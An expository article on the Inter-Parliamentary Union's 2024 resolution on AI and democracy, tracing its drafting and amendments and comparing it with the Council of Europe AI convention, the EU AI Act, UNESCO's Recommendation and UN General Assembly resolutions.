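# The Inter-Parliamentary Union's 2024 AI resolution and its place among international AI rules

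## The IPU resolution: how it was made and what it asks

On 17 October 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organization of national parliaments, adopted a resolution titled "The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy, human rights and the rule of law". The resolution is not binding and contains 25 requests, on subjects from deepfakes to training for members of parliament. By then, the Council of Europe had adopted a treaty on AI in May, the European Union's AI Act had entered into force in August, and UN member states had agreed the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation, in September. Members of parliament wrote the IPU resolution, whereas governments negotiated the treaty and the Compact.

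### What the IPU is, and what its resolutions can do

The IPU was founded in 1889 and is based in Geneva. Article 1 of its *Statutes and Rules* (2025) defines it as the organization of "the Parliaments of sovereign States". Under Article 3, a parliament may apply to join if it exists in accordance with its country's laws, represents the population and functions on the country's territory. The article does not require that the parliament be freely elected, and delegations from China, Iran and Russia took part in the Assembly that adopted the AI resolution, alongside those of Canada, France and India.

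According to IPU (2026), 184 of the world's 189 national parliaments are members of the IPU. The newest member, the parliament of Naoero (Nauru), joined at the October 2026 Assembly in Arusha, according to the IPU's British group (BGIPU, 2026). The IPU also has 15 Associate Members, which are regional assemblies such as the European Parliament (IPU, *About us*).

The US Congress was not an IPU member when the resolution passed, so the legislature with the most direct authority over many of the leading AI companies had no part in the text. *Results of the proceedings* (2024), the official record of that Assembly, lists 181 members and includes "readmission" of Congress among the aims of the Governing Council, the IPU's steering body. The IPU President told the Council that the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had expressed interest in possible membership.

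IPU resolutions have no legal force over anyone's AI policy. Article 12 of the Statutes gives the Assembly, in which members' delegations meet twice a year, the power to make "recommendations expressing the views of the Organization". Under Article 7, members must submit resolutions to their own parliament, pass them to their government, "stimulate their implementation" and report the results to the IPU. The article sets no penalty for members that fail to do this, whereas under Article 5 a parliament two years behind on its dues normally loses its vote.

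It is hard to tell how well the duty works. Each year the IPU surveys a selection of members about follow-up, and in 2024, according to the IPU, 81% of them answered. Of those, 76% said they had relayed Assembly decisions to their parliaments, or about 62% of the parliaments asked. Nearly half went further, for instance by revising legislation or holding debates. These figures are self-reported and cover IPU decisions in general, so they give only a rough idea of how parliaments might follow up on a resolution on AI.

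### From Luanda to Geneva

The resolution began with a debate among interested delegates at the IPU Assembly in Luanda, Angola, in October 2023. Two of them, Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania, became co-Rapporteurs, the members who draft a resolution and steer it through. The preparation consisted mainly of three online workshops between parliamentarians and outside experts, according to the explanatory memorandum to their draft, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (Rempel Garner and Lugangira, 2024).

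The workshop of 22 January 2024 covered the technology itself. Its speakers were Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, and Inma Martinez, who chaired the experts' group of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative. The workshop of 15 February covered AI's effects on society, with talks by the economist Joel Blit, the Kenyan government adviser Philip Thigo, who sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and Tawfik Jelassi, an Assistant Director-General of UNESCO. The last workshop, on 6 March, covered regulation, with talks by Martin Ulbrich of the European Commission, Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN technology envoy's office, and Carol Roach of the Bahamian economic affairs ministry. Later that month, officials from two UN agencies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, addressed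 the IPU committee responsible for the draft.

The drafters therefore heard from people close to the EU's legislation, UNESCO's work and the UN process before they began writing. The memorandum lists no speaker from the Council of Europe, whose treaty was then nearing completion.

Another workshop, during the March 2024 Assembly, produced two themes that recur throughout the resolution. Participants argued that a handful of corporations in the Global North should not dictate government policy on AI, and that regulation should take account of countries in the Global South. Tulia Ackson, the IPU President, told them that parliaments would have to build a regulatory framework "almost from scratch".

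The co-Rapporteurs' draft of 25 July 2024, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (Rempel Garner and Lugangira, 2024), has ten preambular paragraphs, which give reasons, and nine operative paragraphs, which make requests. It gives one sentence each to legislation, deepfakes, tools for tracing the origin of online content, education and international cooperation. It does not cover surveillance, jobs, redress for victims or disclosure by companies.

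Twenty-six parliaments then sent in 194 amendments, and the Forum of Women Parliamentarians, the IPU's body for women members, sent three more. The final text, the IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024), has 15 preambular and 25 operative paragraphs. Nine of the operative paragraphs come from the draft and 16 are new. Nearly all the new ones can be traced, often word for word, to the parliaments' proposals, which the IPU compiled on 10 October in a document also titled *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024).

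| Proposed by | New operative paragraphs (number in the final text) |
|---|---|
| Romania | Digital divides (2); girls and women in science and technology (8); parliaments' capacity (14); parliamentary input to international bodies (24) |
| Bahrain | Research on global challenges (21); disclosure by companies (22); cybersecurity standards (23) |
| France | Transparency, accountability and redress (5); bias in data and algorithms (9) |
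| Bahrain and Sweden | Effects on the labour market (15) |
| Germany | Against the "decoupling" of data sets and AI models (19) |
| South Africa | Linguistic and cultural diversity (12) |
| South Sudan | Public awareness (16) |
| Sweden | Independent research (20) |
| Thailand | Surveillance and biometric categorization (18) |

Paragraph 7, on gender-based violence, matches none of the parliaments' proposals. It probably came from the Forum of Women Parliamentarians, though this is an inference from its subject.

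The Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights worked through the amendments on 14 to 16 October and adopted the revised text by acclamation. The full Assembly, with delegations from 129 member parliaments present, adopted it unanimously the next day. The IPU's account of the concluding sitting contains no reservations about it, though it does record reservations about another resolution that day. Argentina, Palestine and Russia objected to the procedure behind the Assembly's emergency item on multilateralism, but then endorsed it. Under Article 16 of the Statutes, the Assembly holds a roll call only if somebody opposes a decision, so "unanimously" means that no delegation objected, not that 129 parliaments each voted in favour.

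### What the 25 paragraphs ask

In resolutions of this kind, the verb that opens a paragraph shows how strong the request is. "Urges" is among the strongest and opens seven paragraphs. "Calls upon" or "calls on" opens five, all addressed to parliaments. The vaguer "calls for" opens seven, all with no addressee. "Invites", the mildest request, opens three, and the remaining three paragraphs begin with "insists", "recommends" and "notes". Twelve of the 25 paragraphs name no addressee, which affects their force at least as much as the verb does.

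**National law.** In its central request, paragraph 4, the Assembly "calls upon" parliaments to "adopt or maintain strong legal frameworks and policies" so that people build, release and use AI responsibly. In paragraph 5, which comes closest to describing what a law should contain, the Assembly "recommends" that the frameworks require transparency, make public and private users of AI accountable, and give recourse to people whose rights the technology violates. It "invites" parliaments to review existing law for loopholes in the protection of democracy, human rights, the rule of law and "State sovereignty". The reference to sovereignty was an addition from Nicaragua and has no counterpart in the resolution's title. The Assembly also "invites" parliaments to keep biased data and algorithms from perpetuating discrimination. It uses firmer language on surveillance and "calls upon" parliaments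 to speed up action against AI-enabled surveillance and biometric categorization for "unwarranted political surveillance", though it leaves each parliament to decide what is unwarranted.

The resolution's most concrete requests concern gender-based violence and deepfakes. The Assembly "urges" parliaments to prioritize preventing gender-based violence that AI generates or facilitates, through better content moderation, accessible reporting mechanisms and procedures for removing illegal content. In paragraph 10 it "urges" legislation against making and distributing deepfake intimate images, most of which, according to the text, are pornographic and target women and girls, and against spreading AI-generated content that propagates hate speech or incites violence. A legislator could start drafting a bill from these two paragraphs, unlike most of the others. The Assembly also makes two gentler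 requests, for tools that help people verify where AI-generated images come from and for laws that widen girls' and women's access to careers in science and technology.

**The Global South and digital divides.** The Assembly "insists" on the equal participation of all countries in debates on AI standards, a verb it uses nowhere else in the resolution. It "calls for" urgent measures to close gaps in infrastructure, connectivity and skills, but doesn't say who should pay for them. It "calls upon" parliaments to promote AI systems that preserve linguistic diversity, including through multilingual training data.

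**Companies.** In the preamble, the Assembly declares itself "alarmed" that big technology companies have lobbied for rules that may primarily benefit them. The committee lengthened this passage during the revision with additions from Germany and Thailand on control of training data and manipulation of personal data. India had proposed replacing it with a line about the need for companies to collaborate on safe AI. The operative text is less specific. In paragraph 22, the Assembly "urges" standards that would require companies to disclose their data usage and the decision-making processes in their AI applications. The paragraph does not specify who would set the standards, which companies they would cover, or whether disclosure would go to the public or to a regulator. Paragraph 23 "calls for" cybersecurity standards for AI systems, again without naming who should act.

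The requests about parliaments' own capacity have the best chance of an effect, because parliaments can carry them out without their governments. The Assembly "calls on" parliaments to train members and staff, establish specialized bodies and hold structured exchanges with researchers and companies. It "urges" them to give high priority to debates about AI and to work with governments on public awareness.

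**International cooperation.** The opening paragraph "calls for" closer cooperation between countries to maximise AI's benefits worldwide while "mitigating risks to humanity". Paragraph 19 "urges" parliaments and the IPU to oppose splitting data sets and AI models into walled-off systems, on the ground that separation encourages censorship. The Assembly also "invites" the IPU to explore ways of bringing parliamentary views to multilateral bodies, and "urges" it to keep AI among its goals. Provisions on the labour market and research complete the 25 paragraphs.

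### How the wording softened

The resolution's most important request is weaker than it was in the co-Rapporteurs' first draft. Rempel Garner and Lugangira had called on parliaments to "quickly develop" strong legal frameworks. The committee accepted Switzerland's proposal to replace that phrase with "adopt or maintain", wording also used in the Council of Europe's treaty. The change removes the urgency and allows a parliament that considers its present laws strong enough to comply by leaving them alone. The committee also added that parliaments should act "effectively and transparently", but this does little to offset the weaker wording.

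Similar edits appear throughout the text. The draft has the Assembly "alarmed" at considerable impacts AI has already had on democracy, while the final version has it "noting" that advances in AI have impacts. In the draft, parliaments were to "urgently review" their legislation, while in the final version they should "give priority to reviewing" it.

Two public accounts of the resolution do not reflect the edits to its text and overstate what the Assembly asked for. The IPU's press release on the Assembly, *Global parliamentary community recommits to multilateralism for peace*, describes the resolution as urging parliaments to "swiftly develop and implement" legal frameworks, which is close to the July draft. The Canadian Group of the IPU's *The Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union leads the Inter-Parliamentary Union’s resolution* (2024) uses "adopt or strengthen".

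### What the text leaves out

The resolution names two international instruments, the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in a paragraph that China proposed. It names no instrument on AI and refers only to "numerous international and regional initiatives", although several parliaments proposed references to the Council of Europe's treaty and others to UN texts on AI.

The IPU's record of the Assembly gives no reason for the omission, so any explanation is inference. The most natural one is the need for consensus. The 129 delegations had to accept the text without a vote, which was easier if none had to endorse a treaty that their country did not negotiate. The committee also left out other divisive proposals, such as Russian and Iranian complaints about sanctions on AI technology and a Swedish reference to lobbying by "totalitarian states". But the need for consensus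 explains the missing treaty better than the missing UN General Assembly resolutions, which governments had adopted by consensus only months before. A simpler editorial rule of listing no AI instruments, to avoid arguments over which ones to include, would fit both cases.

The lack of any operative paragraph on elections or disinformation is more surprising, because the resolution is about democracy. The preamble describes the danger of disinformation at some length. Bahrain proposed legal safeguards for elections, France proposed measures against disinformation campaigns, and Denmark and Thailand wanted to add disinformation to the paragraph on deepfakes. None of these proposals reached the operative text. The committee also left out a French recommendation for regulatory bodies to supervise AI development and a German call for compulsory watermarking of AI-generated content.

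The resolution has no deadlines, targets or means of enforcement. The committee scheduled a debate on implementation for the following Assembly, and the concept note, IPU's *Follow-up on implementation of the 2024 resolution* (2025), set it for 8 April 2025 in Tashkent. A year later, the same committee adopted a motion, IPU's *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), which describes the resolution as a "comprehensive mandate" for parliaments and the IPU. The debate and the motion keep the subject on the agenda but do not oblige parliaments to do anything.

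Apart from the phrase "risks to humanity" in paragraph 1, the resolution does not address catastrophic risks such as severe accidents, large-scale AI-assisted attacks or the loss of human control over advanced systems. The word "safety" does not appear in it. The cybersecurity paragraph covers protecting AI systems from attackers, but not attacks that AI itself might carry out. The drafters must have known about catastrophic risk, because Bengio, the first speaker at their first workshop, is among the best-known scientists to have warned of it in public. None of the 26 parliaments raised loss of control in their amendments either. Thailand came closest, with a request for "an adequate degree of human oversight of algorithmic decision-making", which the committee did not adopt.

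The October resolution leaves out military AI because the IPU had already dealt with it in March 2024, when its previous Assembly adopted a separate resolution, "Addressing the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapon systems and artificial intelligence". The IPU's *Summary Records of the Proceedings* show that the March text came through a different committee, the one on peace and international security. Austria proposed an amendment to the October preamble that would have recalled the March resolution and its warning that such weapons endanger human rights when they lack control and explicit regulation. The committee handling the October resolution left that reference out too, so the resolution does not mention even the IPU's own earlier text on AI.

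## The two binding texts: the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act

Several parliaments wanted the IPU resolution to name the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. The treaty and the resolution both cover human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 European states and is separate from the European Union, which has its own AI law, the EU AI Act. The Convention and the Act are both binding. The Convention creates duties for states, which must then have suitable laws of their own, while the Act applies directly to companies and public bodies and carries fines. In December 2026 the Convention was still not in force, while much of the Act already applied.

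### What the Framework Convention requires

The Convention mostly sets goals and leaves the means to each party (a state, or the EU, that has ratified it). Article 1 requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (treaty text as reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). Parties must adjust these measures to how severe and likely the harm is.

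Article 5 requires parties to seek to prevent uses of AI that undermine democratic institutions, and to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. It covers elections and disinformation without naming them, while the IPU committee kept both out of the resolution's operative paragraphs. The treaty therefore goes further than the resolution on democracy.

The provisions on remedies are more practical. Article 14 requires parties to ensure that people can complain to an authority about an AI system and have enough information to contest decisions that rest on it. This duty applies only to the extent that a party's other international obligations already require remedies, so the article strengthens existing rights more than it creates new ones. Under Article 16, parties must also have measures for identifying and reducing risks, including, where appropriate,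 tests before a system's first use. Article 26 requires an independent oversight body with adequate powers and resources (Council of Europe, 2024). The IPU committee did not adopt a similar proposal from France.

The treaty is weakest on private companies. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which need only conform with the treaty's object and purpose. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations so far. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The United States,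 the United Kingdom and Canada have signed without declaring a choice.

Article 3 also excludes national defence from the treaty entirely. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. Research and development is exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

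Representatives of the parties follow up on the treaty through a Conference of the Parties, where they discuss problems, make recommendations and consider amendments. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty creates no court or fines and gives individuals no way to bring a complaint at international level.

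### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Convention, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. No further ratification had become public by early December. The EU completed its ratification on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

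Under Article 30, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more are still needed. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the waiting period of at least three months would delay entry into force until 1 April 2027.

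None of the EU's 27 countries has signed in its own name. The three ratifications from Council of Europe member states will therefore most likely have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

### The four amendments on the Convention

Four EU countries tried to add references to the treaty to the IPU resolution, according to the IPU's compilation of amendments. France and Romania each proposed a preambular paragraph welcoming it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Lithuania wanted the preamble to describe it as having "the potential to become the global standard". Germany went furthest by proposing an operative paragraph that recalled the treaty's main commitment and its "encouragement to all States to become signatories". That paragraph would have replaced the request that parliaments review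 their existing laws. The committee adopted none of the four proposals.

Lithuania and Germany both overstated how open the treaty is. Lithuania's amendment described it as "open to all States to join", but Article 30 limits signature to Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that took part in the negotiations. Nine states and the EU had signed when the IPU Assembly voted. Under Article 31, other states can join only after the treaty is in force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agree to invite them. Most of the 129 delegations in Geneva would have been endorsing a treaty that their countries could not yet sign, which makes the need for consensus a more convincing explanation for the treaty's absence from the resolution.

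The omission mattered in practice because many countries cannot ratify a treaty without their parliament's approval, and this treaty lacks ratifications. A request that parliaments in signatory states take it up would have given them a specific task, although none of the four amendments asked for quite that much.

The resolution does share one phrase with the Convention. Switzerland proposed the words "adopt or maintain", which also appear in ten of the Convention's articles. Germany's amendment, in the same compilation, used them to describe the Convention, and a Swiss diplomat, Thomas Schneider, had chaired the Convention's negotiations. It is therefore plausible that Switzerland borrowed the phrase, but its amendment does not mention the Convention and the phrase is standard in trade agreements, so the match does not prove where the wording came from.

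### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act is much more detailed than the Convention and sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5, the strictest tier, prohibits practices including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV.

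High-risk systems rank below the prohibited practices. They include systems that employers use to select staff, systems that police use to assess evidence, and systems for influencing how people vote. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. A lighter tier carries only transparency duties. Chatbot users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and providers must mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. Germany called for a similar rule, compulsory watermarking, but the IPU committee rejected it. Most other uses of AI, such as spam filters, face no new obligations.

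The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must document the models, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Paragraph 22 of the IPU resolution also calls for disclosure by companies, but in far less detail. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act's preamble lists risks from such models, including help with biological weapons and a loss of human control, neither of which the IPU resolution covers.

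Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For smaller companies, the maximum in each case is the lower of the two amounts.

The EU AI Act applies to providers, importers and others that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based (Cooley, 2026). A company in California or Shenzhen therefore has to follow the Act for what it sells in the EU, but not for what it sells elsewhere. However, the Act also covers providers and users of AI in other countries if people in the EU use the system's output.

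The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time. The amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It delayed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in employment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). The transparency duties kept their original date (Cobalt, 2026). The regulation also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Deepfake intimate images are among the few subjects on which the IPU resolution makes a concrete request.

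| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; most rules on fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market |
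| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery (originally 2 August 2027) |

The delay also affects the Convention, because the EU has declared that it will carry out its treaty obligations regarding private companies through the AI Act. If the Convention enters into force in 2027, much of the Act that the EU intends to rely on will not yet apply.

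No amendment submitted by the IPU's deadline named the Act, but Thailand's proposal on surveillance, which became paragraph 18 of the resolution, used similar language. It referred to "unacceptable AI practices" and gave "biometric categorization" as an example. The Act uses the first phrase in its preamble for the practices it prohibits, and the second as a technical term. As with "adopt or maintain", the similar wording does not establish that the Act was the source.

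### One case under all three texts

Suppose that an interior ministry films a demonstration and runs the footage through software that infers each marcher's political opinions from their face.

| | IPU resolution | Framework Convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Parliaments | States that have ratified | The ministry and the software's provider |
| What they must do | Speed up efforts against the privacy violation | Protect privacy, manage the risks and assess whether a ban is necessary | Stop: supplying or using the system is illegal |
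| Redress for the marchers | Recourse under national law, which paragraph 5 recommends | Information, a way to contest decisions and a complaint to an authority | A complaint to the national supervisory authority |
| Penalty | None | None in the treaty | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for the provider; each EU country decides whether it can fine public bodies |
| Status in December 2026 | Non-binding | Not in force | The ban has applied since February 2025 |

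Paragraph 18 of the IPU resolution's final text describes the practices as "unacceptable" but does not call for a ban. It asks parliaments to "accelerate efforts to tackle information privacy violations" and leaves them to judge which surveillance is "unwarranted".

The Convention would require more of the state, but the state would largely judge its own conduct. Article 16 requires a party to assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses that it "considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considers its software compatible with all three would not have to make that assessment. It would still have to give the marchers privacy safeguards and a way to complain, unless it invoked national security.

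Only the AI Act prohibits the practice outright, and its ban is narrower than the term "biometric categorization" suggests. The ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It would not cover software that sorted the marchers by age or gender. The Act also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and the categorizing of biometric data in law enforcement. The preamble gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, which suggests the exemption does not cover inferring political opinions, but the exemption's wording is loose enough for a police force to argue otherwise.

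Different rules apply if the ministry wants to identify the marchers. The Act bars police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in specified serious crimes. Each use normally needs prior authorization from a court or an independent authority. The Act treats identifying the marchers later from recordings as high-risk rather than prohibited, so most of the safeguards for it will not apply until December 2027.

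The Act does not apply at all to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body operates them. If an intelligence service ran the same software on the same footage for national security alone, the ban would not apply.

### What the resolution adds to binding law

The resolution adds almost nothing for the interior ministry of an EU country, which is already subject to binding law. The Act prohibits the software, names who is responsible and provides for fines, while paragraph 18 calls for unspecified "efforts". Paragraph 5, on transparency, accountability and recourse, also adds little, because the Convention and the Act both cover these subjects in far more detail.

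National security is the main exception. Political surveillance is often the work of security services, and both binding texts let governments exempt much of what those services do. Paragraph 18 has no such exemption. Within the EU, the Act leaves this area to national law, so it would be up to national parliaments, to which the resolution is addressed, to restrict such surveillance. But the resolution gives them little guidance, because it does not mention security services or suggest what a law should contain.

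The stronger argument for the resolution is that it covers more countries. The IPU has 184 member parliaments and the EU has 27 member states, so at least 157 of those parliaments are in countries where the AI Act is not domestic law and the Convention is not yet in force. Even if every signatory ratified the Convention, neither text would bind the countries of at least 137 member parliaments. Many of these countries are in Africa and Asia, and most of their governments had no part in negotiating either text. Paragraph 18 gives their legislators an international statement on biometric surveillance that their own delegations may have helped to adopt. An opposition member can quote it in a debate without appearing to import European law.

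But a resolution is much weaker than a law because it does not bind those it addresses. Delegations from China, Iran and Russia took part in the Assembly that adopted paragraph 18 unanimously, but their governments do not have to change anything as a result. The IPU's follow-up figures show that most of the parliaments it surveyed pass its decisions on, but not that they legislate on them. The resolution has an audience that the binding texts lack, but it is unclear whether that audience will act.

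The AI Act's rules for companies do not fill this gap, because its bans cover supply and use within the EU. A European company could sell the software from the example to an interior ministry on another continent without breaching Article 5. Export controls might stop the sale, but if they did not, the marchers would have to rely on their own country's law for protection.

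## The non-binding texts: UNESCO's Recommendation and the UN agreements

The IPU resolution covers far more countries than the Convention or the AI Act, but governments had already agreed several non-binding texts on AI with worldwide reach: UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, two UN General Assembly resolutions in March and July 2024, and the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The IPU resolution repeats some of their wording without naming them, and on a few subjects its recommendations are weaker than those governments had already accepted.

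### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture. Its General Conference, in which all member states sit, adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first widely adopted global standard on AI ethics.

The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It then sets out ten principles, including proportionality, privacy and human oversight, and turns them into measures for governments in eleven policy areas, including data, health, education and work. Most of these measures ask governments to promote or encourage something. A few passages are firmer, especially those stating that nobody should use AI for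 social scoring or mass surveillance and that humans should not cede life-and-death decisions to it.

UNESCO has since published two tools for applying the Recommendation. The Readiness Assessment Methodology helps a government find gaps across the whole country, including in its laws, institutions and skills. The Ethical Impact Assessment is used to examine a particular AI system, ideally before a public body buys or uses it.

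UNESCO's constitution obliges member states to submit each new recommendation to their competent authorities within a year, and to report on what they have done about it. For the AI Recommendation, reports are due every four years. The IPU's Statutes impose a similar duty, and neither carries a penalty. UNESCO asks its members specifically about the AI Recommendation, whereas the IPU's annual survey covers Assembly decisions in general, so UNESCO is better placed to learn how members have acted on its AI advice. UNESCO's weak point is the United States, which was not a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

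UNESCO asks governments to set aside public money for gender-responsive schemes and to include a gender action plan in national digital policy. The IPU resolution does not mention budgets, although parliaments approve them. It instead calls for laws that widen girls' and women's access to careers in science and technology. The IPU text is more specific on gender-based violence, with requests on deepfake intimate images, reporting mechanisms and the removal of illegal content.

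In its Recommendation, UNESCO encourages governments to study how translation tools and voice assistants affect human languages, including the danger that endangered ones fall out of use. Paragraph 12 of the IPU resolution is instead about the AI systems themselves and the languages in their training data.

The Recommendation also covers more of an AI system's life cycle, which it defines as running from research and design through monitoring to termination. The IPU resolution uses the term "life cycle" once, in paragraph 12. Elsewhere it uses phrases such as "creation, deployment and use", which leave out testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Czechia proposed a paragraph for the preamble on protecting human rights throughout the life cycle, but the committee did not adopt it.

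None of the 26 parliaments that submitted amendments by the deadline named UNESCO's Recommendation, although a UNESCO official had spoken at one of the drafting workshops. The committee struck out references to the Convention and the UN texts, but it had no reference to the Recommendation to remove.

### The American and Chinese resolutions

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as resolution 78/265, was the Assembly's first resolution on AI. Fifty-five countries had co-sponsored the US-led draft by 11 March 2024, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March. By then it had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to Lederer's *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (2024).

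The UN resolution encourages states to develop domestic rules for AI, support testing systems for risks before release, and let users and outsiders report vulnerabilities and incidents. It also promotes human oversight, and redress for people harmed by automated decisions. The IPU resolution includes redress but not testing, incident reporting or human oversight. Both texts favour tools for tracing where online content comes from. The UN text gives watermarking as an example, "where technically feasible and appropriate", while the IPU text does not mention it.

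Most of these requests are heavily qualified. States should act "where appropriate" and in line with their "national priorities and circumstances". In paragraph 5, however, the General Assembly "calls upon" states, without any such qualification, to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

Paragraph 5 of the General Assembly resolution calls on an interior ministry to stop using software that infers marchers' political opinions from their faces if the software breaches human rights law. The ministry could deny that it does. The IPU resolution asks parliaments only to "accelerate efforts" against such practices. UNESCO's text is also firmer than the IPU's on mass surveillance. Governments had therefore accepted stronger language on the subject twice before parliamentarians took it up. Civil society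 groups cited the General Assembly resolution in 2026 when they asked for bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

The IPU resolution is distinctive in its treatment of democracy. The words "democracy" and "rule of law" do not appear in resolution 78/265. When introducing that resolution, the American representative raised elections and warned that AI-generated content could undercut the integrity of political debate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The text refers only to "information integrity", and it does not address deepfake intimate images or gender-based violence.

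China led the second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), or resolution 78/311. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July 2024. It had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States, according to Bloomberg (2024), which called the text "largely symbolic". It addresses how developing countries can acquire the means to build and use AI, and encourages richer states to offer training, joint research laboratories, financing and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so no company has to hand over its technology.

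Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary and the American one "more general". They overlap a good deal. Both resolve to bridge digital divides, and both exclude military AI. China's Resolution 78/311 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and Fu argued that proposed US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI were incompatible with that, as Lederer reported. The American text, Resolution 78/265, had already recognized a need for greater collaboration to provide such an environment, and China's version turned this into a direct call on the international community.

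Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The text China obtained is narrower, supporting a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation. The resolution's one firm instruction is a request that the Secretary-General report on the obstacles developing countries face at the session beginning in September 2025.

Three parliaments wanted the IPU preamble to recall these resolutions, according to the IPU's compilation of amendments. Pakistan cited 78/311 and its passages on the widening digital divide. Thailand cited 78/265, which it called a "landmark", and Romania cited both. The final text cites neither, but their wording got in by other routes:

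- The IPU resolution's opening line, on the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, is identical to the opening line of both UN resolutions. China proposed it.
- Paragraph 12, on linguistic diversity, is almost word for word a sub-paragraph of resolution 78/265. South Africa, a co-sponsor of that resolution, proposed it without naming the source and left off the closing reference to large language models.
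- The preamble refers to countries that may face "unique challenges" in keeping up with "the rapid pace" of AI. This comes from a Thai amendment whose wording is closer to a UN News summary of resolution 78/265, reproduced in Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, than to the resolution itself.

### The Compact and Romania's amendment

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on international cooperation. The Compact covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI. On AI, governments committed to build capacity in developing countries, make national rules more compatible, and promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. They also agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI.

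Romania proposed that the IPU preamble welcome the Compact. The IPU's final text keeps nearly everything in Romania's paragraph except the Compact.

| | Romania's amendment | Final IPU resolution |
|---|---|---|
| How the passage begins | "Welcoming the adoption" of the Compact | "including the following considerations" |
| Who calls for the approach | "the Global Digital Compact" | "ongoing initiatives" |
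| The approach | "balanced, inclusive and risk-based" | "balanced, inclusive and risk-based" |
| The aim | "open, sustainable, fair, free, and secure future for all" | "open, sustainable, fair, free and secure future for all" |

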